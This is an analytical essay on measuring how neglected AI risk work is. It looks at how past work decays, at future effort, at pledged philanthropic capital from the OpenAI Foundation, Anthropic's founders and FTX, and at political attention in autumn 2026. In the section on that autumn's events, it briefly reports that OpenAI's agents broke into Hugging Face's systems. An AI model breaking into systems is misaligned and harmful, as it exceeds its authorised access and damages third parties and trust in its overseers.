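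Policy proposals can lose most of their value in a day. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest AI models, after its supporters had spent months negotiating the text. Some of that work remained useful, because the state senator who introduced SB 1047 brought back parts of it in SB 53, which became law in 2025.

Contacts can disappear just as quickly after an election. An adviser who spent 2024 getting to know the appointees carrying out President Biden's executive order on AI would have had to start again in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order and brought in his own appointees.

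Laws and institutions tend to last longer. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and companies have to follow it even if the people who argued for it have since changed jobs. The UK's AI Security Institute started in 2023 under a Conservative government and continued under Labour after the 2024 election.

If past work loses value at a steady rate δ, the stock of work that still counts is:

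surviving person-years = current full-time staff / [ln(1 + g) + δ]

For work that loses 20% of its value each year, δ is −ln(0.8), or about 0.22. The table below uses the 21% and 30% growth rates again, with invented rates of loss:

| Value lost each year | Technical | Governance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in either field | 3,170 | 1,910 | 1.7 |
| 20% in both | 1,460 | 1,030 | 1.4 |
| 5% in technical work, 20% in governance | 2,500 | 1,030 | 2.4 |
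| 20% in technical work, 5% in governance | 1,460 | 1,590 | 0.9 |

A moderate difference between the two fields in how long work lasts is enough to reverse their order. When both fields lose their past work faster, the ratio moves closer to the 1.2 for current staff, because recent work makes up more of what is left.

It is unclear whether technical or governance work loses value faster. Technical methods have to keep up with new models, but most policy proposals fail and officials change jobs. Governance work probably varies more in how long it stays useful, since a few laws last for decades and a great many briefings are forgotten. An average rate would hide this variation, so an analyst might do better to list the surviving laws and institutions separately.

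Losing past work is bad for a field but can make the next person to join more useful. If a new kind of model makes the old tests worthless, somebody has to design new ones, and the easy projects are available again. Lasting work can also create opportunities instead of using them up. The AI Act gave European officials rules to interpret and enforce, so an engineer who joins them can probably do more than she could before the Act. A large stock of past work is therefore only weak evidence that the good projects are gone.

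### Effort still to come

A problem that hardly anyone works on today may get plenty of attention before it does harm. Oesterheld lists potential future contributions as a complication in judging neglectedness. 80,000 Hours says it has no general way to handle them, but suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are now.

It also gives future effort as a reason not to give any area an extremely low neglectedness score. This looks like a slip, because a high score on its scale means a neglected problem, so future effort is a reason to avoid extremely high scores.

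Another argument for choosing neglected problems depends on future effort. Feng argues that other people are unlikely to give a neglected area much attention later, so a newcomer's work is less likely to duplicate theirs. This is sometimes true, but it fits AI risk poorly. Technical and governance work were both tiny in 2015 and grew quickly afterwards, so the small amount of work then was a poor predictor of how much other people would do.

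A related argument is that analysts comparing long-lived problems should count the work done over each problem's whole duration, including future work. Suppose a government can pay for one sea wall, and two towns have none. One town will flood in 2030 and the other in 2090. The towns look equally neglected if we count only current spending, but taxpayers will have sixty more years to protect the second. Counting all the harm a problem could do over a century, but only this year's work on it, makes the problem look more neglected than it is.

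The argument seems right, but it doesn't mean help for the second town can always wait. If its wall would take fifty years to build, or developers are about to build houses on the only suitable land, someone has to act early. Averaging the effort over a century would also be misleading for AI, because work done after a catastrophe can't prevent it.

For AI risk, the relevant total is the work people will have done by the time the danger arrives. If technical work keeps growing at 21% a year and governance work at 30%, and past work keeps its value, the totals in five years will be about 8,200 person-years for technical work and 7,100 for governance. In ten years they will be about 21,300 and 26,300. Which field has less total work therefore depends partly on when the danger arrives.

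Nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive. Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating risk mitigation across time* argues that people may be underinvesting in scenarios where it comes soon, even though he considered those scenarios relatively unlikely. Work that would help in those scenarios has to happen now, whereas many other people will have had time to help if AI comes late.

As a rough illustration of this effect, suppose there is a 20% chance that the danger arrives in two years and an 80% chance that it arrives in ten. Technical work will total about 4,600 person-years by then in the early case and 21,300 in the late one. If returns are logarithmic and everything else is equal, an extra person-year now does about 4.6 times as much good in the early case as in the late one. The early case therefore accounts for slightly more than half of that person-year's expected value, though it is only a quarter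 as likely.

Even models built to decide when to spend forecast other people's work poorly. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* lists its poor treatment of outside research as a critical limitation, particularly for people who expect advanced AI to take longer. The model also keeps the rate of diminishing returns constant over time. If AI systems do a lot of technical research, any forecast based on human staff could be far too low. AI systems might help governance less if the main delay is getting legislators or rival governments to agree.

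### Which measure suits which decision

A researcher choosing a question, or a donor paying her to study it, should mainly look at past work that still holds up. She can learn more about a single question by reading the literature than from an estimate of person-years for the whole field. If the best-known results all concern models nobody uses any more, the question may be more open than she would guess from the number of papers.

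Someone who can start immediately on a task with a deadline should look at current effort. An experienced evaluator deciding which of two models to test next month needs to know how many people are already testing each one. The same applies to a lawyer with a week to comment on a draft rule.

A student has to look further ahead. If she starts a five-year doctorate today and both fields grow at the illustrative rates, governance will have about 18% more staff than technical work when she finishes, although technical work has more today. She will also inherit whatever people in both fields have learned by then. The forecast is too uncertain to settle her choice, but she shouldn't choose governance just because it has fewer people this year.

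A donor comparing AI with a problem that will last for centuries should count the work expected on each problem over the same period she uses to judge its importance. If she thinks the danger from AI could come within a few years, she should give extra weight to work that would be ready by then. A grant to train schoolchildren as future researchers might add many person-years of work that come too late.

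## Money pledged but not yet spent

At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, had about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares. That is roughly 300 times what the funders in Manifund's bulletin gave to AI safety that year. But the foundation granted only about $41 million in 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing. Almost all of the grant money went to community groups that don't work on AI risk.

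Committed capital is money that someone has pledged or set aside for a purpose but hasn't yet spent. How much of it a donor should count depends mainly on how close it is to paying for actual work.

### From wealth to work

| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assets held | Someone owns wealth that could pay for the work | They spend it on something else |
| Public pledge | They have announced a gift | They change their minds or lose the money |
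| Legally bound funds | A charity or charitable fund owns the money | It supports other causes or waits for decades |
| Approved grant agreement | A funder has agreed to pay a particular recipient | The funder withdraws or goes bankrupt |
| Cash paid | The recipient has the money | The recipient can't find the right staff |
| Work done | The staff have done what the grant was for | The work turns out to be useless |

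Money doesn't always go through these stages in order. The OpenAI Foundation's shares already belong to a charity, so they are legally bound to charitable purposes, but those include curing diseases as well as reducing AI risk. A donor-advised fund similarly lets a donor commit money to charity before choosing what it will support. She puts money or shares into an account run by a charity and gets a tax deduction immediately. She can't take the money back, but she can recommend grants from it later, usually with no deadline.

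Some pledges come with a deadline. Warren Buffett has said that four family foundations will receive all his Berkshire Hathaway shares by the end of 2034. US private foundations have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year to avoid a tax. *Γουόρεν Μπάφετ* (2026), an article in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, puts this minimum at $8 billion or more for the four foundations in 2035. The rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which isn't a private foundation. If it did, the foundation would have to spend about $8.4 billion a year.

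Money announced by smaller AI safety funders may never be spent. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund reports that the money seems never to have arrived and that the fund's website no longer mentions the promise. Jaan Tallinn offered Lightcone Commons $10 million if other funders also gave $10 million. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation three days after announcing it.

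### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation had about $14 million at the start of 2025. OpenAI's restructuring that October gave it a stake of about 26% in the company, plus rights to more shares. Investors have since valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion (Nairametrics, *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation*, 2026), so a quarter of the company would be worth over $300 billion. A stock market listing would make it easier for the foundation to turn shares into cash, but OpenAI has delayed its listing.

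In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", its name for preparing society for the risks of AI. It gave no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 the foundation promised $1 billion over the next year.

By late September the foundation had announced $815 million in commitments, approved over $750 million in grant agreements and paid nearly $200 million, according to Inside Philanthropy figures that Manifund cites. The $815 million includes the approved and paid amounts, so adding the three figures would overstate the total as almost $1.8 billion.

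In the eight months to December, the foundation approved $1 billion in grants and paid out hundreds of millions, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. It reached its one-year goal early because the goal counts approved agreements rather than cash paid out. But a little over a year after the $25 billion pledge, it had approved only 4% of that sum in grants.

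The OpenAI Foundation moved faster with a smaller pledge. OpenAI announced $50 million for nonprofits in July 2025, and the foundation awarded $40.5 million of it that December. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that a later round of $9.5 million completed the commitment. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports that a second $50 million went to 163 nonprofits in October 2026 for community services, arts and local journalism. So the foundation can distribute money quickly, but that money does not make work on catastrophic AI risk any less neglected.

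The share that does help is hard to estimate. As of November, the foundation still hadn't listed $130 million or more of its AI resilience grants, which would be about 13% of the $1 billion. AI resilience also includes protecting young people from AI's effects, so the share for catastrophic risk could be lower.

The nonprofit's past giving is not much of a guide to its future giving. In 2024 it gave away only $7.6 million, including $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 for alignment research at Berkeley, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Those two grants made up about a quarter of the total, and in 2025 the share going to such work was close to zero.

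### Anthropic's founders and employees

Anthropic's seven co-founders have all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) cited a Forbes estimate that each was worth about $3.7 billion, which would make the pledges worth about $21 billion in total. The estimate did not reflect fundraising talks that valued Anthropic at $350 billion, almost double its previous valuation. By June the valuation was $965 billion, according to a later Fortune article (2026).

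At a valuation of $900 billion, the same pledges would be worth about $90 billion if the founders own 13% of the company. Their value more than quadrupled in a few months without any new pledges, and it could drop just as quickly if the share price fell. The founders have said they intend to give, but they still own the shares and haven't said how much would go to AI risk.

Employees can also give shares, and Anthropic has a generous donation-matching programme. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Nan Ransohoff, 2026) cites an estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion in employees' donor-advised funds when the company was worth $350 billion. Scaling that to a $900 billion valuation gives $51 billion to $103 billion, so the $60 billion Ransohoff uses is towards the low end.

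In October 2026 Anthropic said it would also put 5% of its shares into a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approved. According to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, the company said the fund might address the effects of AI on workers, for example, but gave few other details. The fund would have $100 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion, a figure that La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) attributes to some analysts. Ransohoff's estimate, published in May, includes none of this money.

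### Two estimates of what is coming

Ransohoff adds $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for its employees, for a total of about $370 billion. She assumes the donors want to spend 10% of this each year, or $37 billion. She calls 10% fairly conservative because foundations typically pay out 5–9% a year and donor-advised funds 20–25%. If both companies doubled in value and the donors aimed to spend 15%, the annual figure would be around $100 billion.

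These figures cover giving to every cause, including medical research, and they describe what donors might want to spend rather than what they will spend. Ransohoff thinks US philanthropy as a whole, which already distributes about $600 billion a year, could handle another $50 billion, but she doubts there are enough projects that these donors would want to fund.

Pierre Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, tried to estimate how much money would reach AI safety in a strict sense. His model starts with $221.5 billion for the OpenAI Foundation and $78.3 billion for Anthropic's founders, then reduces these amounts to account for how much the owners can turn into cash, how much they pay out each year and which causes they choose. His total of $310.7 billion also includes a cautious $10.9 billion for Anthropic's employees, but his main forecast of annual funding excludes it.

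In his base case, annual funding for AI safety rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays almost flat until 2035. The OpenAI Foundation supplies $3.17 billion of the $6.84 billion, or 1.4% of its assets each year. Anthropic's founders supply $3.68 billion, or 4.7% of their much smaller assets. A change of one percentage point in the founders' combined stake in Anthropic would change the annual total by about $326 million.

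Chuzeville also models how much money the field could use well. He estimates only $0.92 billion for 2028, about four times his 2025 baseline of $0.22 billion. Roughly $20 billion of the $34 billion on offer between 2028 and 2032 would have to be held for later or spent on building up the field. From 2033 the field could use everything donors offered, and by 2035 it could use more than twice what they offered.

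He calls this a scenario rather than a forecast, and some of it already looks doubtful. Funders expected to give about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, twice what he estimates the field could use well in 2028. His definition is narrower, and some of the 2026 money will pay for work in later years. Even so, either his limit is too low or funders are already giving more than the field can use well. The jump in 2028 also depends on both companies' shares becoming easy to sell around then. OpenAI has since delayed its listing, although its foundation approved $1 billion in grants without one.

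### A formula for pledged money

A pledge can be turned into a comparable sum by multiplying four things:

money to count = amount × probability of payment × share reaching the problem × discount for delay

The discount is there because money may be less useful later, for instance because the danger might arrive first. If money loses usefulness at a rate of r a year and arrives in t years, the discount is 1 / (1 + r)^t.

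Here is the formula applied to the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge. The amount is real, but the other inputs are guesses. For simplicity, the discount uses the average delay, which is half the payment period.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Amount pledged | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| Probability of payment | 60% | 95% |
| Share reaching AI catastrophic risk | 3% | 20% |
| Payment period | 20 years | 6 years |
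| Annual discount rate | 10% | 5% |
| Discount for delay | 0.39 | 0.86 |
| Money to count | $170 million | $4.1 billion |
| Money to count per year of payments | $9 million | $680 million |

With the low inputs, the pledge is worth less per year than several small AI safety funders already give. With the high inputs, it is worth more than Manifund's 2025 total for AI safety giving. Most of the difference comes from the share of the money that reaches the problem, which varies almost sevenfold, while the probability of payment varies by a factor of 1.6. A list of the foundation's AI resilience grants would therefore narrow the range more than a better forecast of OpenAI's share price.

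The result is an expected amount, and putting it straight into the neglectedness formula can be misleading. Suppose a field is sure of $500 million a year and has a 50% chance of another $4 billion. Its expected funding is $2.5 billion, and an extra $1 million is 0.04% of that. But the extra $1 million would increase funding by 0.2% if the $4 billion didn't arrive and by 0.02% if it did. The average of those two increases is 0.11%, almost three times the 0.04% figure.

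If returns are logarithmic, the value of a donation depends on the average percentage by which it increases funding. A donation does much more good if the pledged money does not arrive, so averaging the funding first leaves out most of the donation's value. It is better to estimate the value of the next dollar with and without the pledged money, then average the two estimates.

### Spreading grants over several years

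Multi-year grants are partly spending and partly committed capital. In 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, according to Manifund. If the grant began in the middle of the year and BlueDot spends it evenly, spending would be about $4.3 million in 2025, $8.5 million in each of the next two years and $4.3 million in 2028. Counting the whole grant in 2025 would overstate that year's spending by more than $21 million and omit the spending in later years.

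The errors cancel out if funders award about the same amount every year, but not in a growing field. Suppose funders make three-year awards totalling $90 million in one year, $180 million in the next and $360 million in the third. If each award pays out in equal yearly parts starting in the year it is made, recipients spend $30 million + $60 million + $120 million = $210 million in the third year. An analyst who counted new awards would report $360 million, which is 71% too high.

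Sometimes the length of a commitment is unclear. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers pledged €50 million to AI safety over three to seven years, which could mean anywhere from about €7 million to about €17 million a year. A donor can use annual spending to judge how much work is happening now, but needs to check how much pledged money a particular group has left before funding it. Redwood Research, for example, has more than $70 million from Coefficient for two years, so a new donor needs to know what Redwood would do with more money.

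### Whether a new donor should count it

The case for counting pledged money is that it may soon pay for the projects a new donor is considering. Suppose she gives $2 million to an evaluation group that the OpenAI Foundation would have funded in full next year. Her grant lets the group start a year earlier, which may be worth a lot, but the work would have happened without her. She might do more good by supporting something the foundation is unlikely to fund.

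Pledged money can also make some grants more valuable. If several billion dollars a year will arrive in 2028, the field will need people who can vet grants and groups that can use the money. Training those people now could do more good than if no new money were coming. The pledge could therefore be a reason to shift spending from ordinary research grants to recruiting grantmakers.

Anyone who counts pledged money has to consider that it may arrive too late or be more than the field can use. A donor can give away billions quickly, as MacKenzie Scott did when she gave more than $19 billion in five years, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος notes. But Scott supports a wide range of existing charities, and her money went to about 2,000 organisations, an average of about $9.5 million each. McAleese's list of the AI safety field has 116 organisations. Giving each of them $9.5 million would use up $1.1 billion,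 even if all the companies and public bodies on the list could accept it. In Chuzeville's base case, six times that much arrives every year.

### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund is a good test of both arguments. It began in February 2022 with money from people at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and planned to give away at least $100 million that year, possibly as much as $1 billion. Reducing AI risk was one of its main aims. By September it had committed about $160 million across all its causes.

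In November FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the company went bankrupt within days. The fund's staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. The people running the bankruptcy later demanded money back from some recipients. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $27 million, all it had received from FTX and FTX's foundation in 2022.

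In the spring of 2022, the Future Fund was a reason to think AI risk had become less neglected. It approved grants quickly, and its funding could easily have overlapped with another donor's. But an analyst who counted the full $1 billion would have included more than six times what the fund went on to commit. Some of those commitments were worthless by the end of the year, and even money that grantees had already received was not entirely safe.

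FTX's collapse also left the field worse off than if FTX had promised nothing. Some people had left jobs or started organisations because they expected FTX money, and they had to look for funding elsewhere. Open Philanthropy paused most new grants in the same areas while it reconsidered its standards. The remaining money had to support more people than before, so the next dollar from a reliable donor became more valuable.

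An analyst using the formula should give a probability to each source of money as well as to each grant. If a hundred grants each have a 95% chance of payment but all depend on one company, there may be a 5% chance that none of them is paid. Chuzeville's forecast depends on two companies in the same industry, and he points out that they are likely to do well or badly at the same time.

FTX's founder had taken customers' deposits, which is partly why the bankruptcy estate could reclaim money that recipients already had. By contrast, an ordinary fall in the value of OpenAI or Anthropic would shrink future grants from today's pledges but give nobody a reason to take back old ones. The money is likely to be most plentiful if AI advances quickly, when it may be most needed. But a serious AI accident could destroy much of the companies' value just when people most wanted to fund safety work.

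### Whether the money can reach governance

This money will probably be easier to get for technical work than for governance. US charities can't support political candidates and can do only limited lobbying. La Nación points out that this rules out political donations by the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic has said its new fund won't pay for lobbying or political giving. Anthropic's founders and employees could support campaigns with their own money, but not with money they have already put in donor-advised funds.

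These limits still allow a lot of governance work. A charity can study which safety tests a law should require, explain the findings to the public or train people who want to become regulators. The limits mostly affect campaigning and lobbying for particular bills, the kind of governance work that Green-Lowe thought already had the worst shortage of people.

Donors' own interests could narrow the choice further. A law that delayed a new model might reduce the value of the shares that fund a donor's grants. Having a stake doesn't always lead to opposing regulation. Anthropic, for example, endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025. But a donor who supports moderate rules might still avoid groups that want to stop the largest companies from training bigger models.

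The OpenAI Foundation has a particularly strong conflict of interest, because almost all its wealth is in the company it controls. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) reported that other nonprofits have raised concerns about its independence. The foundation's website describes its AI resilience programme as support for "practical technical solutions". Alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined its board in September 2026, which might help direct money to technical safety. The foundation can still fund governance work, but governance groups now have less reason to expect a grant.

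Some governance groups may not want pledged money that comes from AI companies' founders or employees. The Astralis Foundation accepts no money from the major AI companies or their employees, according to Manifund. A policy group that took a large gift from an AI company's founder might find it harder to persuade legislators that its advice was independent. Such a gift would do less harm to an interpretability lab's credibility, because other researchers can check its results.

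To avoid this problem with its own investments, Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures would by default donate all their equity in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. This is meant to keep Coefficient's AI policy funding from depending on companies that the policies would affect. Manifund reports that Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. Any profits will pay for malaria prevention, so they shouldn't count as future money for AI risk.

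Because of these obstacles, an analyst should separately estimate the share of a pledge that reaches each field. Suppose a donor gives away $1 billion a year, with 10% going to technical work and 1% to governance. That would add about 42% to the middle estimate of philanthropic spending on technical work in 2025, but only 9% to the middle estimate for governance.

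## Political attention as a resource

Besides staff and money, AI governance groups need political attention, which is the limited time and priority that officials, legislators, media and voters give to an issue. A donor can pay an analyst to draft a bill, but the bill won't advance unless a committee chair puts it on the agenda, and donations don't give the chair more time.

Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that in September 2026 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill. More money for the bill's supporters wouldn't have given the Senate more time to debate it.

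### How attention differs from money

A Senate committee that spends a morning on AI can't spend that morning on drug prices, whereas other foundations can keep paying for mosquito nets when one foundation doubles its AI grants. Voters face a similar limit when a pollster asks for their top issue. In the November 2026 midterm elections, about 4 in 10 named the economy and 3 in 10 the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), leaving about 3 in 10 for everything else, including a war with Iran.

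Political attention also fades. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle that many issues go through. Experts worry about a problem long before the public does. Then a dramatic event alarms people, and they are briefly enthusiastic about solving it. Once they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to pay, they lose interest and move on to a newer problem. Downs thought the old problem usually kept slightly more attention than it had at the start, and that programmes and agencies created during the period of enthusiasm tended to survive. So people can't save attention as they save money, but a law or an agency can preserve some of its effects.

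The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a proposal has its best chance when officials recognise a problem, somebody has a workable solution ready and the political mood favours action. He called such moments policy windows. They close quickly, so anyone who starts drafting a proposal after one opens will often be too late.

More political attention doesn't always help the people who seek it. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones found in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that policy tends to stay stable for years and then change fast, often when an issue's public image changes and new institutions take it up. For example, supporters of nuclear power used early public enthusiasm to build institutions that promoted the technology. Critics later used hostile attention to break the supporters' control of nuclear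 policy.

AI policy also attracts hostile attention. President Trump often talks about AI, but his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before their release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

### What the polls measure

Polls from autumn 2026 could support very different claims about how much Americans care about AI, depending on the question. Gallup (2026) asks an open question: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup's *Most Important Problem* table has no separate row for AI, and the nearest category is the advancement of computers and technology.

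Other pollsters name AI in the question. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an October survey by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, that let people choose several issues that mattered to their vote. Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) gives the AI result from the AP Voter Poll of roughly 100,000 midterm voters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports an exit poll about AI data centres. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the most direct, because it covers the risk to human survival.

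| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, August to October | Computers or technology is the country's most important problem | 1% |
| AP Voter Poll, November | AI was a "crucial" factor in their vote | about 25% |
| AP-NORC, October | AI is among the most important issues for their vote | 35% |
| CBS News, November | AI data centres were a major factor in their vote | over 50% |
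| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Guardrails for AI are very or somewhat important | 91% |

The 1% is useful because it shows what people bring up unprompted, when they could name prices or war instead. But it is a poor guide to what Congress will do, because legislators regularly pass laws on subjects that hardly any voter would name, such as aviation safety. The figure also covers every kind of worry about technology, so the share thinking of an AI catastrophe could be much smaller.

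The 73% figure has the opposite problem, because the pollster mentioned human survival and respondents gave up nothing by agreeing. Only 38% were very concerned. Quinnipiac also found that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. That is a real trade-off, but most people don't expect to lose much if AI develops more slowly. Support might fall once they learn what they would have to give up, as in Downs's cycle.

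In polls about voting, AI does compete with other issues. In the AP-NORC survey, 85% included the economy and 35% included AI. However, someone who chose AI might have been thinking about jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. In another AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same about protecting workers (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

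The gap between 91% and 1% is probably more useful to an advocate than either number. Very few people still need to be persuaded that guardrails are a good idea, but most of the work of getting voters to put them ahead of other issues remains to be done.

### Mentions, bills, news and officials' time

The simplest measure of politicians' public attention to AI is how often they mention it in legislative records, a count that Stanford HAI has included in its AI Index. A senator who welcomes a chip factory adds as much to this count as one who warns about extinction. Searching for a narrower term such as "superintelligence" used to help, but Trump has renamed AI "super intelligence" in federal documents, so that search would now return a lot of ordinary government business.

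Bills are easy to count, but they also take little effort to introduce. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed pausing advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had safety rules in place. They also proposed permanently banning AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. Both versions of the bill went to committee, and neither has become law. Sanders plans to reintroduce the proposal when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. If Casar does the same, a database will contain four bills for one idea that neither chamber has voted on.

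A bill count also doesn't show whether a bill would strengthen or weaken oversight. For example, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, was rewriting it to override only less strict state AI laws. A version that also overrode stricter state laws would count as the same amount of attention.

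Hearings are a better measure because they take up members' time, but many aren't about catastrophic risk. In early December, for example, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to House and Senate panels after a scandal that raised questions about chip sales to China. News volume has the same weakness. The scandal was probably one of the biggest AI stories of November, but a reader could have followed all of it without learning anything about loss of control.

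Officials' time is closest to what advocates need, but it is the hardest to measure. The European Commission publishes a list of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists, which shows who met them but not how long anyone spent reading a proposal afterwards. An analyst could ask congressional offices how many staff hours they spend on dangerous AI capabilities each month, but offices have little reason to keep such records or share them.

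### When attention to AI grows and attention to catastrophe shrinks

Data centres attract political attention that has little to do with catastrophic risk. In the CBS News exit poll, big majorities opposed having one built in their community. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres, of which about 33 were restrictive and passed. Voters were mainly worried about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

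Suppose a state senator has one adviser for technology and energy, who works 160 hours a month. The hours below are invented.

| Adviser's hours a month | Before the data-centre dispute | During it |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 10 | 70 |
| Safety rules for advanced AI | 20 | 10 |
| Everything else | 130 | 80 |

The senator's attention to AI rises from 30 hours to 80, but attention to catastrophic risk falls by half. An analyst who counted the senator's speeches on AI would conclude that governance had become much less neglected, even though it had become harder for a safety group to get a meeting.

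The dispute could still help the safety group later. A senator who has already taken on AI companies over electricity prices may be more willing to take them on over testing. But stopping a data centre in one town mostly moves it to another, and Landes is right that a vote about noise doesn't commit anyone to supporting a ban on superintelligence.

The same confusion affects how people read the election. Lau and colleagues say voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI policy, and cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. CBS reports that a similar share said this about "AI data centers". American networks usually share an exit poll, so both figures may come from the same question. If so, the mandate could be largely about data centres.

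### What changed in autumn 2026

Two events set off much of the autumn's attention to catastrophic risk. In July OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says he thinks these events did more than anything else to build support in Congress for action. He wants much stricter rules, so he isn't a neutral observer. But the timing fits his view, since Congress returned from recess in mid-September to urgent warnings and little agreement on what to do, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026).

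On 23 September, the day Sanders unveiled his bill, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Two days later, the US announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a way for companies to police themselves.

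Gallup's figure stayed at 1% between August and October, and Quinnipiac found that 53% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Counts of bills, briefings and summits, by contrast, would have shown a surge. Those counts were closer to the truth in this case, because politicians had started spending more time on the subject. They were still a poor guide to results, since the briefing, the accord and the dialogue produced no binding rules for AI companies.

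Democrats won control of Congress in November, with 56 of 100 seats in the Senate and at least 259 of 435 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. House members from both parties then started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members and plans to help write bills and look into the causes of AI incidents. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, hadn't ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. This dispute fits Baumgartner and Jones's view that the committee that controls an issue can do a lot to shape policy on it.

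None of this adds much to a headcount. If 25 caucus members each assigned a quarter of one adviser's time to AI risk, that would equal about 6 full-time staff, or 1.2% of the 500 governance workers in McAleese's estimate. But the change might matter a lot to someone who can explain to those advisers what an incident report should contain.

It also matters which politicians are paying attention, because more speeches by Democrats who already agree wouldn't bring a veto override any closer. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. If every Democrat votes yes, that requires 11 Senate Republicans and about 31 House Republicans.

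Wiblin says Democratic and Republican voters feel roughly the same about AI. They do seem to have similar views on safety rules, but they differ more on how fast AI should develop. In the AP-NORC poll, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. A Republican senator therefore has less reason to vote for a pause than for a safety standard.

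These thresholds also make the usual assumption of smoothly diminishing returns a poor fit for legislation. *Against neglectedness*, an essay on the EA Forum, objects to using the framework where work does little good until somebody combines it at the end. A bill facing a certain veto is in much the same position with 61 Senate votes as with 66. Winning over those five senators may be very valuable, but only if somebody also wins over the 67th.

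### Does attention replace advocates or make them more useful?

On one view, an additional AI safety advocate adds less than she would have in 2024, because political attention has grown and other groups may now make the case without her. In December 2024, Green-Lowe had to tell congressional offices that whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. Two years later, legislators were setting up their own caucus, and Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, had released a plan for mandatory incident reporting and government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

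Wiblin argues that attention increases the value of people who can use it. He guesses that overcoming Trump's opposition will take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack, and that willingness to act could then be 10 or 100 times greater than today. The legislators who join the debate then will typically know much less about AI and will have to explain whatever they do to an angry public. He wants people to draft good laws now, while they have time to think.

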